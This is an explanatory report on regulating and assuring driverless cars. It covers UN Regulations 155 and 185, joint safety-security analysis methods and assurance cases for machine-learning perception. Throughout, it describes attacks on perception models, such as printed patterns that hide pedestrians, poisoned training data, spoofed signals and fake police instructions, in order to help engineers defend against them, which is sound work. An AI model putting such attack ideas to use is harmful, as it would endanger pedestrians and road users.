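Approval under Regulation 155 has two stages. The manufacturer first shows an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system covering development, production and the years after production. The authority then issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer then submits its risk assessment, protective measures and test results. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes that these requirements closely match ISO/SAE 21434, so the threat analysis described earlier supplies much of the evidence.

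An annex to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats in seven groups, including threats to the manufacturer's servers, the car's communications and its software updates. The manufacturer has to consider every threat in the annex "as well as any other relevant risk". If the manufacturer leaves out a listed threat, the authority must refuse approval.

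The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The UK government's *International Vehicle Standards* (2025) sets out a plan to make it compulsory in Great Britain in stages, ending in July 2029. Countries that belong only to the 1998 Agreement have no equivalent global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum wrote a cybersecurity recommendation for them. American and Canadian car makers therefore have no UN cybersecurity rule to certify against. China's own cybersecurity standard has been compulsory for new models since January 2026.

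### Who checks which file

The table sets the two regulations side by side for a driverless car sold in Europe.

| | Regulation 185 | Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Company procedures | Safety management system | Cybersecurity management system |
| File for the vehicle | Safety case | Risk assessment, measures and test results |
| Test of sufficiency | As safe as a competent and careful driver | Measures proportionate to the risks |
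| What the file must cover | Driving situations in the operational design domain | Listed threats and other relevant risks |
| Authority's own checks | Audit, review of the safety case, tests of driving | Certificate, document checks, tests of protection |

In both cases the reader is a type approval authority or a testing organisation working for it. The two approvals are separate and nothing in the table requires the same reader for both, so a Dutch authority could approve the driving while a German one approved the cybersecurity.

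The authorities have found a similar split within Regulation 155, where one country may certify the management system and another approve the vehicle. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should do both, so that it could assess them together, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). An earlier paper objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities. The proposal would not combine the cybersecurity file with the safety case.

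According to Bennett Jones, the 2026 rules require cybersecurity controls throughout the vehicle's life, procedures for software updates and reports of cybersecurity incidents. These duties make a manufacturer protect the driving system, but they don't amount to a second threat analysis. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security, describes the cybersecurity part of the rules as consistent with Regulation 155 and with Regulation 156, which covers software updates.

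Under the 2026 rules, someone must be able to switch off the driving system remotely and keep it off until it is authorised again. This is useful if a faulty update makes a fleet dangerous, but it also creates a security risk. An intruder who could send the same command to a fleet the size of Waymo's could strand almost 4,500 cars, some of them at junctions or in front of ambulances.

British officials raised a related gap at a cybersecurity meeting in April 2026. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer, so this requirement does not cover it. If someone broke into the operator's computers, the cars might receive unauthorised commands that looked genuine. The officials suggested that manufacturers should identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. Safety engineers would have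 to assess what happens when a car stops in each location, because the security team cannot tell from a stop command alone how much harm it would do.

### Attacks on what the car sees

The printed pattern that hides pedestrians from a camera does not fit neatly into either file. The closest entry in the annex to Regulation 155 covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet used to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox. An engineer could reasonably extend this entry to a printed pattern in front of a camera. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the pattern does nothing to the camera or any other component. A manufacturer that left the pattern out would not have omitted a listed threat, and an authority that wanted it covered would have to rely on the regulation's wording about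 other relevant risks.

The safety case has a similar gap. Bennett Jones mentions foreseeable misuse, user interaction and collision avoidance, and UN News mentions the duty to show that there is no unreasonable risk, but neither mentions deliberate attacks on perception. The general duty is broad enough to include such attacks, so an authority could ask for evidence about them, but a manufacturer could argue that they belong in the other file.

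The best argument for including the poster is that the benchmark is a competent and careful driver, who would easily see a pedestrian in front of a striped hoarding. A car that misses the pedestrian does worse than that driver in that scene. The manufacturer could reply that the benchmark applies to driving as a whole, and that one doctored crossing hardly changes the average over millions of miles. The draft guidance does not settle whether to compare worst-case or expected loss, because it leaves the method of comparison to the manufacturer.

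Tests by the assessors may not help either. If they choose scenarios from a safety case that contains no misleading patterns, they have little reason to print one. However, they could do so at little expense by making a few patterns with a publicly available detection model, placing them beside the test track and repeating the pedestrian runs.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a draft proposal to count any threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit as a reportable incident. If a poster caused a crash, the manufacturer would report it only as a collision, because a poster does not threaten a control unit.

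The rules also require cars to respond to some messages that anyone could fake. Draft guidance on instructions from police and other road safety staff includes sirens, audio messages and written signs. Someone in a reflective jacket with a printed sign could send a robotaxi down the wrong street. The benchmark gives less protection here than with the poster, because a careful human driver might well obey the same person. The draft allows a remote member of staff to step in and judge the instruction, but the connection to that person must then be secured too under Regulation 155.

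Trapping a robotaxi with traffic cones may fall under a different requirement. The rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, which under the draft guidance does not include ordinary waiting and slowing down. A car that stands at a junction for an hour because of a cone is disrupting traffic, whoever put the cone there. An authority could use this requirement to ask how the company would move the car, without first deciding whether the cone was an accident or an attack.

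### How aviation connects the two

Aircraft manufacturers also have separate safety and security processes, but with a defined exchange of information between them. Safety engineers list the ways a system can fail and grade each by its consequences, up to catastrophic. Security engineers work in parallel, following an industry standard called ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States. They take the graded list and look for attacks that could cause the failures. They then report the attacks and the planned protections to the safety engineers, who check whether a protection could itself cause a failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has required protection against such attacks for new designs of large aeroplanes since 2021 and accepts the standard as a way to demonstrate it. The equivalent for cars would be to require safety engineers to give the security team failures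 such as "does not brake for a pedestrian". The aviation process covers unauthorised electronic interaction but not physical attacks, so a pattern painted on a runway to mislead a landing camera would probably fall outside it too.

Approval of AI in aircraft is at an earlier stage. EASA published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for public comment. The proposal focuses on systems that assist people or work with them, so a pilot or controller can still overrule the model. Industry groups in Europe and the United States have been writing a joint standard for developing machine-learning components, ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. A driverless car is a harder case to approve because nobody on board is expected to notice the model's errors.

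## Methods that join the two analyses

Aircraft makers analyze safety and security separately and exchange results at set points. Some engineers and researchers have instead tried to examine accidents and attacks together. The simpler methods merge only the search for causes. Others also merge the risk ratings, which is harder because attacks, unlike accidents, have no frequencies.

### How safety and security measures affect each other

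*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 joint methods and assesses how well each can express four relations between safety and security. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Stronger seat belts and encrypted passenger records |
| Reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A radar beside the camera helps in fog and against a printed pattern |
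| Conditional dependency | One holds only if the other does | A cap on insulin works only if no intruder can reset the pump's clock |
| Conflict | A measure for one harms the other | A remote stop can halt a faulty fleet but gives attackers a target |

Kolb and colleagues illustrate the conflict between safety and security with a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. They modelled the door in Alloy, a language whose software searches for situations that break a rule. When they required that everyone be able to escape, burglars could get in unless the researchers also assumed that the building never caught fire. A push-bar door, which opens freely only from the inside, would avoid the conflict.

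The relation between safety and security can also change with the circumstances. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) reports a case study in which the same events interacted in different ways. For example, a car's memory for road signs helps against hidden signs but not against false ones. Conflicts may also be easy to overlook. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* gives the example of a firewall that wrongly blocks genuine messages, which in a driverless car could include the command to brake.

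The remote stop that the new UN rules require is hard to redesign to suit both safety and security, because it has to reach every car quickly, which is also what an intruder would want. Suppose a company with 4,500 cars limits the command to 100 cars a minute. An intruder who goes unnoticed for five minutes can then strand only 500 cars. But after a faulty update, the company needs 45 minutes to stop its whole fleet, and some cars keep driving with the fault during that time. To choose the limit, safety engineers must estimate how dangerous a faulty car is compared with a stranded one, and security engineers must estimate how soon someone would notice an intruder.

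Training can create a similar conflict inside an AI model. In adversarial training, developers alter training images to fool the model, then teach it the right answers for those images too. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT measured the effect in 2018 on a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

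| Training | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training made the model far more resistant to attack, but its errors on ordinary photographs rose from 4.8 to 12.7 per cent. With these figures, it reduces total errors only if an attacker has altered more than about one photograph in six. Attacks on roads are far rarer than that, so ordinary training would give the lower expected loss, though adversarial training would still give the lower worst-case loss. Later methods have narrowed the gap, and the figures for a pedestrian detector would differ. Adding a radar avoids this conflict because it leaves the camera model unchanged.

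### STPA, step by step

Several joint methods build on a hazard analysis called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that older methods such as fault trees treat an accident as a chain of failures and miss accidents in which nothing failed. In one of their examples, brake pedals broke in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than necessary. Correcting the software was the better remedy because stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom.

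STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, either a person or a program, gives commands and receives feedback, and the engineers ask how it could give a dangerous command. The method has four steps, shown here for the driverless car that brakes for pedestrians.

1. **Losses and hazards.** The engineers list what nobody involved would accept, such as a death, a damaged car or a leak of personal data. Then they list the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "The car does not keep a safe distance from people" is a hazard, but "the camera fails" is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas advise grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.
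2. **Control structure.** The engineers draw who or what controls what. The driving software commands the brakes, and the cameras and wheel sensors send back information. Above the software, a remote operator can stop the car and the manufacturer can update it.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the engineers ask when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to end it too soon or too late.
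4. **Loss scenarios.** The engineers work out why each unsafe action could happen. The controller may have wrong information or a badly designed rule, or a correct command may never reach the brakes.

The fourth step of STPA, building scenarios, relies most on the analysts' imagination. Thomas's slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), describe a more formal method, meant partly to give more guidance to newcomers who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

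Unlike HARA, STPA does not start from malfunctions or rate exposure, so engineers can list "the car stands still in a dangerous place" as a hazard even when the car is working as designed. This covers cases where people trap robotaxis. STPA also assumes the worst conditions, which suits the analysis of attacks.

### Adding deliberate causes

STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson introduced in 2013, keeps the first three steps and adds deliberate acts to the fourth. For pedestrian braking, the scenarios might look like this.

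| Unsafe control action | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not brake for a pedestrian | Fog hides the person | Someone prints a pattern that hides the person |
| It brakes when nobody is there | The model mistakes a statue for a person | Someone sends false laser echoes |
| It brakes too late | A computer is overloaded | An intruder floods the network with messages |
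| It releases the brakes too soon | A passing van hides the person | An intruder deletes the person from the list of detections |
| The brakes do not carry out the command | A cable breaks | An intruder blocks the message |

Engineers can then look for one measure that addresses both causes in a row. In the fourth row, storing a record of recently detected people would help against both, provided that the intruder could not alter the record.

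The method's developers argue that engineers should begin with the losses and the system's weaknesses because attackers are too many and too varied over time to list first. Engineers who follow this advice can still miss attacks. When they use STPA-Sec, they ask how the camera's information could be wrong, but they will not think of the printed pattern unless someone on the team knows that patterns can fool a model. They will consider poisoned training data only if the control structure includes the people who collect the data and train the model.

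Some newer cars use a single model to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The diagram has one box in place of a conventional car's detector, tracker and planner, so the engineers have fewer commands to examine. *UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a version of STPA for such systems and notes that earlier studies mainly examined individual modules of conventional ones.

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) describes an automotive case study in which STPA-Sec worked best at the concept stage and was not enough on its own. STPA-Sec also gives no risk rating, so engineers still have to decide which scenarios matter most.

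### Extending the older methods

Other researchers have added attacks to methods that safety engineers already use. The advantage is that engineers know the forms, but *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) criticises such methods for working upwards from individual parts or functions instead of starting with the whole system.

SAHARA, which Macher and colleagues published in 2015, adds security scores to hazard analysis. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes it as HARA combined with a variation of HARA for security. Engineers score each threat by the resources and know-how an attacker needs and by how serious the result would be, then pass the threats that could endanger people on to the hazard analysis. The printed pattern would score low for resources and know-how and high for seriousness,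 so engineers would pass it on to the safety team. Johnson and Kelly like that the method brings safety and security specialists together, but warn that the meetings take a lot of time and that everyone in them must be competent.

Schmittner, Ma and colleagues at the Austrian research institute AIT combined failure mode and effects analysis with a systematic search for threats, and called the result failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). In the table for a car's camera, engineers might enter a dirty lens as a failure and a laser aimed at the lens as an attack, and trace both to the same effect on braking. Each row covers one part and one cause, so the table is poorly suited to finding attacks that need two weaknesses at once.

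In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines the connections between a system's parts and asks what would happen if each flow of data were missing, late or wrong. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, describe a HAZOP, published by the University of York, of a self-driving research car. Their team included security specialists and focused on the connections of the machine-learning components that detect objects and combine sensor data. They assumed a skilled and well-informed attacker, because once a car is on sale, anyone can buy one and practise on it.

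They found that a hardware fault and a deliberate act on the camera's connection could contribute to the same hazard. If the cruise control fails, the car makes an emergency stop, and frequent emergency stops are dangerous. They recommended checking that the camera feed is live and that the image quality is good. These checks would help with a dead or blinded camera, but they could miss a printed pattern, which can appear in a sharp image. They also found that false data about the target speed could make the car drive into obstacles that its lidar had already detected. The car was a research vehicle not built to automotive standards, so a production car might have fewer weaknesses.

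### Combining fault trees and attack trees

Fault trees and attack trees have the same structure, so engineers can join them. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that crashes into a person. In its fault tree, the crash happens if a rotor is damaged or the drone goes out of control, and the drone goes out of control if it miscalculates or loses messages. The paper then adds an attacker who floods the drone with traffic as a second cause of lost messages. The attacker must identify which components receive messages and must also generate the traffic.

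The combined tree makes it easy to see where an attack contributes to an accident, but its probabilities are difficult to calculate. Suppose messages can be lost in two ways, each with a probability of 50 per cent. In a fault tree, where both may occur by chance, the combined probability is 75 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). Kolb and colleagues point out that an attack tree uses the higher of the two values, on the assumption that the attacker takes the best route, which would give 50 per cent. When one cause is a fault and the other an attack, neither rule clearly applies.

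The engineers also need a probability for the attack itself. Pekaric and colleagues built a toolchain that generates the combined trees and takes this probability from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the likelihood that someone will exploit a published software vulnerability. They left out profiles of particular attackers because security experts would have to write them by hand and an inaccurate profile could create false confidence. The tool can recalculate the risk while the drone is operating, for example after it switches to different software components. However, EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation anywhere, which may differ from the likelihood of an attack on this drone. It also has no score for a printed pattern, because the pattern exploits no published software vulnerability.

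Seven of the 14 methods in the survey by Kolb and colleagues combine fault trees and attack trees. Only five of the 14 can express all four relations in the earlier table, and none introduced a new measure of how safety and security affect each other. Most researchers had tried their methods only on small examples. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction between safety and security was still poorly understood.

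### One grade for both risks

Some methods go further and give accidents and attacks a common rating. Agrawal, Achuthan and colleagues (2021), in *Threat/Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, merged the two procedures into one framework and tried it on a rear-view camera. Yufeng Li, Wenqi Liu and colleagues developed a more detailed version in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (2024). They start with STPA, trace each unsafe command to a component, and ask whether the component could fail by accident or through one of six kinds of attack. They then look up a single risk level in a table. The table follows a simple sum:

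Risk level = S + C + F − 2

S is the severity and C the controllability, both from 0 to 3, and F is the attack feasibility from 1 (very low) to 5 (high). Negative results count as 0. Level 1 corresponds to QM, levels 2 and 3 to ASIL A, 4 and 5 to B, 6 to C and 7 to D. Levels above 7 exceed normally acceptable risk. Each level also corresponds to a security level from 1 to 5.

The researchers applied this to emergency braking in an experimental car. They rated braking when nothing was near at severity 2 and controllability 3, and the attacks that could cause it at feasibility 3. This gave a risk level of 6, which corresponds to ASIL C and security level 4. ISO 26262 would also give ASIL C if the car were often in traffic (S2, E4, C3).

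The two results can differ because attack feasibility replaces exposure. Failing to brake for a pedestrian has a severity and a controllability of 3. The remote intrusion in the earlier threat analysis scored 30 points and had very low feasibility, so its risk level would be 5, or ASIL B. The printed pattern scored 8 points, so its risk level would be 9, which is off the scale. ISO 26262 gives ASIL D in both cases, because the braking could fail without an attacker. A team that considered only the intrusion would set the ASIL two levels too low. It could avoid this by keeping the ISO 26262 ASIL and using the matrix only for attacks, but it would then have two ratings again.

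Another approach keeps the two risks separate and models how they depend on each other. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) uses a copula, a function that combines the probabilities of separate events into the probability that all of them happen. Suppose a car has a 1 in 100 chance of a hardware fault within a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. If the attack works only on cars with the fault, perhaps because the fault disables a security check, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

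The probability that at least one of the two failures happens falls only slightly, from 1.1 to 1 per cent. Dependence therefore matters most where one part is supposed to protect against the failure of another. Li, Liu and Li proved that the chance of both failures rises with the strength of the dependence, and found in simulations that prompt security patches lower that chance. They assumed that attacks become more frequent over time according to a fixed formula. A manufacturer would have to estimate the attack rate and the strength of the dependence for its own cars, and rarely has data on either.

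### Automating the search in medical devices

Software can help engineers with the many scenarios in a joint analysis. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reviewed five STPA tools and found that three cover only device failures, not attacks. SAMD, the tool that Hallajiyan and colleagues used to analyse five FDA-cleared devices, automates part of STPA-Sec. Engineers supply the control structure and documentation. SAMD identifies the technologies in them, such as Bluetooth or an operating system, and looks up each one in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A language model then selects the vulnerabilities that could let someone feed false data to the AI component and describes how an attack might proceed.

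SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57, of which the researchers judged 36 relevant. They also checked 22 of the 108 it rejected and found no mistakes, although a sample of that size can't rule out about a dozen relevant ones among the 108.

Two other language models judged the attack descriptions, and the accuracy they gave averaged 95.3 per cent across the five devices. Four devices scored 100 per cent, but the fifth, which examines images of the retina, scored 76.5 per cent and accounted for 17 of the 36 descriptions. Counting each description equally lowers the average to about 89 per cent. SAMD took about three minutes for the retinal device, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Hallajiyan and colleagues still recommend that a person review the results. They used older models such as GPT-4o, and current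 ones would probably make fewer errors.

The method is best at finding routes through ordinary software, such as a weak Bluetooth link. It would not find poisoned training records, because the catalogue lists flaws in software products. Manufacturers often keep details of their devices secret, so an outside analyst who uses only public documents will also miss some technologies.

### Together or apart

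There is little evidence that joint analysis finds more than separate analyses do. None of these studies gave the same system to a joint team and to two separate teams and compared the results. STPA's developers report that it finds the scenarios that fault trees and failure mode analysis find, and many others, with less effort, but this compares safety methods with each other, and the developers have an interest in STPA. The 2024 study of emergency braking compares methods by their features, such as whether they cover both hazards and threats, and does not count what each one found. A shared procedure also does not guarantee that accidents and threats are kept separate, since Pavlitska and colleagues ran both analyses on one perception system and still listed accidents as threats.

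Johnson and Kelly make the most detailed case for keeping the analyses separate. Security teams are often small and short of skilled people, so they may be unable to attend every meeting of a large safety team. Specialists who judge the other field's risks may be overconfident because they don't know what they are missing. A single combined number also hides the uncertainty in an attack's rating, as the risk matrix above does.

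The two fields also work at different speeds. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches may come out before engineers can repeat a joint analysis. Safety engineers prefer to change a proven system as little as possible. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a seminar in Germany saw this as the main difficulty in combining the two fields.

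The strongest reason to join the analyses is that safety and security teams often don't talk to each other. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a survey of 95 safety practitioners, most respondents agreed that the two groups rarely interact when they set requirements or assess a system, and that this harms safety work. The experts at the seminar agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 do not provide a clear method for including security risks in safety assessments, so companies have invented their own. Without early contact, engineers may discover a conflict such as the remote stop only after they have built the system, when changes cost more.

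Johnson and Kelly propose a compromise in which each team does its own analysis and they exchange information at agreed points. The teams could begin by sharing the first three steps of STPA, which are the same for accidents and attacks, and so use one list of losses, one control diagram and one list of unsafe commands. They could then search for causes and rate the risks separately, and meet again to compare the measures they propose. This would take much less work than a full joint analysis and would still reveal most conflicts.

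The safety and security teams need to work more closely together on an AI component. A security patch for a radio usually doesn't change the braking software, but retraining a pedestrian detector to resist a new pattern changes its weights and may make it worse at detecting people in fog. The safety team therefore has to retest the model each time the security team has it retrained.

Secrecy makes such contact harder. Johnson and Kelly note that safety engineers value openness, while a detailed account of a system's weaknesses would help an attacker. The security team could report only the consequence, for example that someone can make the car miss a pedestrian at a chosen crossing, which is enough for the safety team to assess the harm and add a radar. But the safety team would need to see the pattern itself to check whether awnings or fences have the same effect, so at least a few of its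 members need access to the security team's confidential findings.

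## Building one assurance case for an AI component

Whether a company analyses accidents and attacks together or separately, it eventually has to convince others that the product is acceptable. Car makers, for example, will have to submit a safety case under UN Regulation 185. An AI component makes this harder because the same weakness can cause an accident or let an attack succeed, but the evidence about accidents is quite different from the evidence about attacks.

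### The parts of a case

An assurance case begins with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence as establishing facts that people can trust, and an argument as the rule that leads from those facts to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. For example, "the model found 99 per cent of the pedestrians in our test" is evidence, and "the model is good enough for city streets" is a claim. The argument has to explain why the test resembles city streets and why missing one pedestrian in a hundred is acceptable.

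Claims also have a context, meaning the conditions in which they are supposed to hold, and they rest on assumptions, which the case uses without proving them. For a driverless car's pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that in daylight, on streets with a 50 km/h limit, it reports pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. If the car starts braking half a second after the detection, at 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres. The engineers might therefore require detection at 30 metres and support the main claim with four narrower ones:

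- Thirty metres is enough. Brake tests support this.
- The model detects pedestrians at 30 metres often enough. The evidence is its results on images that the developers never saw.
- Those images resemble the streets where the car will drive. The engineers compare them with traffic counts and weather records.
- The model works as well in the car as in the laboratory. Runs on a test track support this.

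The case might assume that the brakes meet their specification, that the lens is clean and that the car can detect when it is getting dark.

Reviewers challenge a case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is genuine. Zhao gives the example of a car whose safety case claims a protective measure for every hazard the engineers identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check could install a software update that changes the perception system's threshold. The safety claim then fails because of a security weakness, which a reviewer who checked only whether the hazard analysis was complete would miss.

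### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of the assurance case that concerns the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces one piece of the argument. Engineers go back to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

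In the scoping stage, developers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the model has to meet. In one example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The model may have to achieve less if the vehicle also has a radar or a human supervisor. The argument links the model's task to the vehicle's hazards, but it assumes that the safety team defined the vehicle's requirements correctly, so any hazard the team overlooked will also be missing from the model's case.

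In the requirements stage, engineers turn the task into measurable requirements. For instance, the model must locate a person to within 5 pixels of the true position and detect anyone present with at least 93 per cent accuracy, whatever the person's pose. The engineers must justify in the argument how they derived these requirements from the task, which takes judgement because a hazard analysis does not produce a figure such as 93 per cent. Security requirements belong at this stage only if they affect the safety of the model's output.

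The data stage requires data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, and the images may lack some of them, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The engineers have to fill such gaps or explain why they do not matter.

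In the learning stage, the developers train several candidate models, compare them on test data and record why they chose one. People independent of the developers then verify the chosen model on separate data. The developers must not see these data, because they might fix the model's errors on particular images without fixing the general weakness that causes them.

Deployment means putting the model into the car and showing that the car stays safe when the model makes mistakes. In one example, the model is right in only 80 per cent of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. At this stage, Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to consider bad inputs, including adversarial ones. Majority voting does not help against a poster that fools the model in every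 frame.

AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. Developers may use these models to plan a car's movements.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK operates only on clear days on a rural road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, but its safety case is still large, with 34 pieces of evidence. The simulator had only eight pedestrian figures. The team trained the model on three and verified it on three others, including a child, so it had to recognise a child without having seen one in training.

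### The case for the whole vehicle

AMLAS covers only the model. UL 4600, first published in April 2020, is a standard for the safety case of a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, as saying that UL 4600 standardises the safety case, not the product. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), includes the roadside infrastructure, services and maintenance that the vehicle depends on. A case for the pedestrian detector would therefore have to cover who cleans the camera lenses and how often. UL lists topics for developers to consider, but expects them to add their own.

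UL 4600 requires a security plan but leaves most details of information security to other standards. It covers foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. An assessor could reasonably treat a misleading poster as a physical attack, although it damages nothing. UL 4600 is therefore clearer on this point than ISO 21448, which excludes feature abuse.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial page by a principal contributor, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team judge its technical content. The company does not have to publish the case. An assessor might therefore confirm that the case has an entry on posters without judging whether the entry is technically sound.

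According to UL Standards & Engagement, a US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of automated trucks to present a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones. The organization publishes UL 4600 and would benefit from such a law.

### Tampering as an assumption

A printed pattern on a hoarding can hide pedestrians from an automated vehicle's detector. How an assurance case addresses this depends on where the company deals with security.

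The simplest approach is to list "nobody tampers with the inputs" as an assumption, but this does not cover the poster, because its owner has not touched the camera or its images. Read literally, the assumption is still true when the car hits someone. Borg and colleagues came close to this approach when they left security out because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. The engineers could widen the assumption to "nobody puts anything misleading in view of the camera", but they have no control over billboards. Hawkins and colleagues want the system to monitor its key assumptions during operation. That is possible for darkness, which a light sensor can detect, but no sensor can detect that a poster is malicious.

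SMIRK shows how an excluded attack can also affect the design. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, the camera model must confirm that it is a pedestrian before the car brakes. A second model then rejects images that look too different from the training data, and a rejected object stays rejected. These rules prevent needless braking, but a poster could exploit them to stop the car from braking, either by hiding the pedestrian or by making the image look too different. The radar cannot trigger the brakes by itself. SMIRK only assists a driver, who can still brake, but the same rules would be dangerous in a driverless car.

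### Two linked cases

Johnson and Kelly's proposed compromise, separate analyses with exchanges at agreed points, also applies to assurance cases. The safety case might claim that the detector finds pedestrians, with test results as evidence. The security case might claim that nobody can alter the car's data or software, with the results of attempted break-ins as evidence. Both sets of results are consistent with the poster, since the detector did pass its tests and nobody has broken in.

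Whether the teams discover the problem depends on what the safety engineers ask the security team. If they ask how someone could change the list of detected people, the security team will probably look at the car's network. The security team has a good chance of thinking of posters if the engineers ask instead how someone could make the car miss a pedestrian by any means. The teams also need to agree which events call for an extra meeting. If they meet every six months and someone publishes a working pattern a week after a meeting, the safety case could be wrong for nearly half a year.

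### Deliberate causes throughout

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) starts from a structured safety case and examines how security affects it, under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Britain's National Protective Security Authority takes the same view in its own *Security-informed safety* (2023), which calls a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. Engineers using this approach ask what someone could do to make each claim false. The table applies this question to one claim from each AMLAS stage.

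| Stage | Claim | Deliberate act that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A remote operator can step in when the model fails | An intruder cuts the connection |
| Requirements | The model finds people against the backgrounds it will meet | Someone puts up a background made to fool it |
| Data | People labelled the training images correctly | Someone adds images with false labels |
| Learning | The developers chose the best candidate | An insider alters the comparison |
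| Verification | The test images cover what the car will encounter | Someone designs a pattern that the tests lacked |
| Deployment | The car runs the model that the testers checked | An intruder installs a different one |

The assurance case now includes the poster, but the engineers may not be able to show that the system handles such patterns safely, because they can test thousands without knowing whether another one would fool the model. If so, they have to change the design, for example by letting a radar trigger the brakes, or weaken the claim to exclude patterns made for this model. With the weaker claim, the authority at least knows what it would be accepting.

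A combined safety and security case takes more work, and engineers have had little guidance on how to structure one. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) offers a framework in response. A company could limit the work by considering deliberate causes throughout the AI model's case and using linked cases for servers and radio connections, where weaknesses are less likely to cause accidents by themselves.

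### What the evidence can support

A test on unseen images supports a claim about accidental misses, within the limit given by the rule of three, but only for scenes like those in the test. Borg and colleagues reported results for the whole test set and for eight subsets, including running pedestrians, children and people at the edge of the image. Engineers could easily add a subset showing people in front of printed patterns.

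Simulation lets engineers vary conditions systematically, but they still have to choose which combinations to run. The pedestrian scenarios for SMIRK had 2,430 possible combinations of position, distance, appearance, walking speed, direction and car speed. Borg and colleagues selected 25 that together contained every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car. These tests might not reveal a failure that requires three values together, such as a child walking straight across the road in front of a fast car. Borg and colleagues also ran versions with slightly changed numbers. A simulator can display a poster, but engineers would still have to test a printed copy, because colours change with the printer and the daylight.

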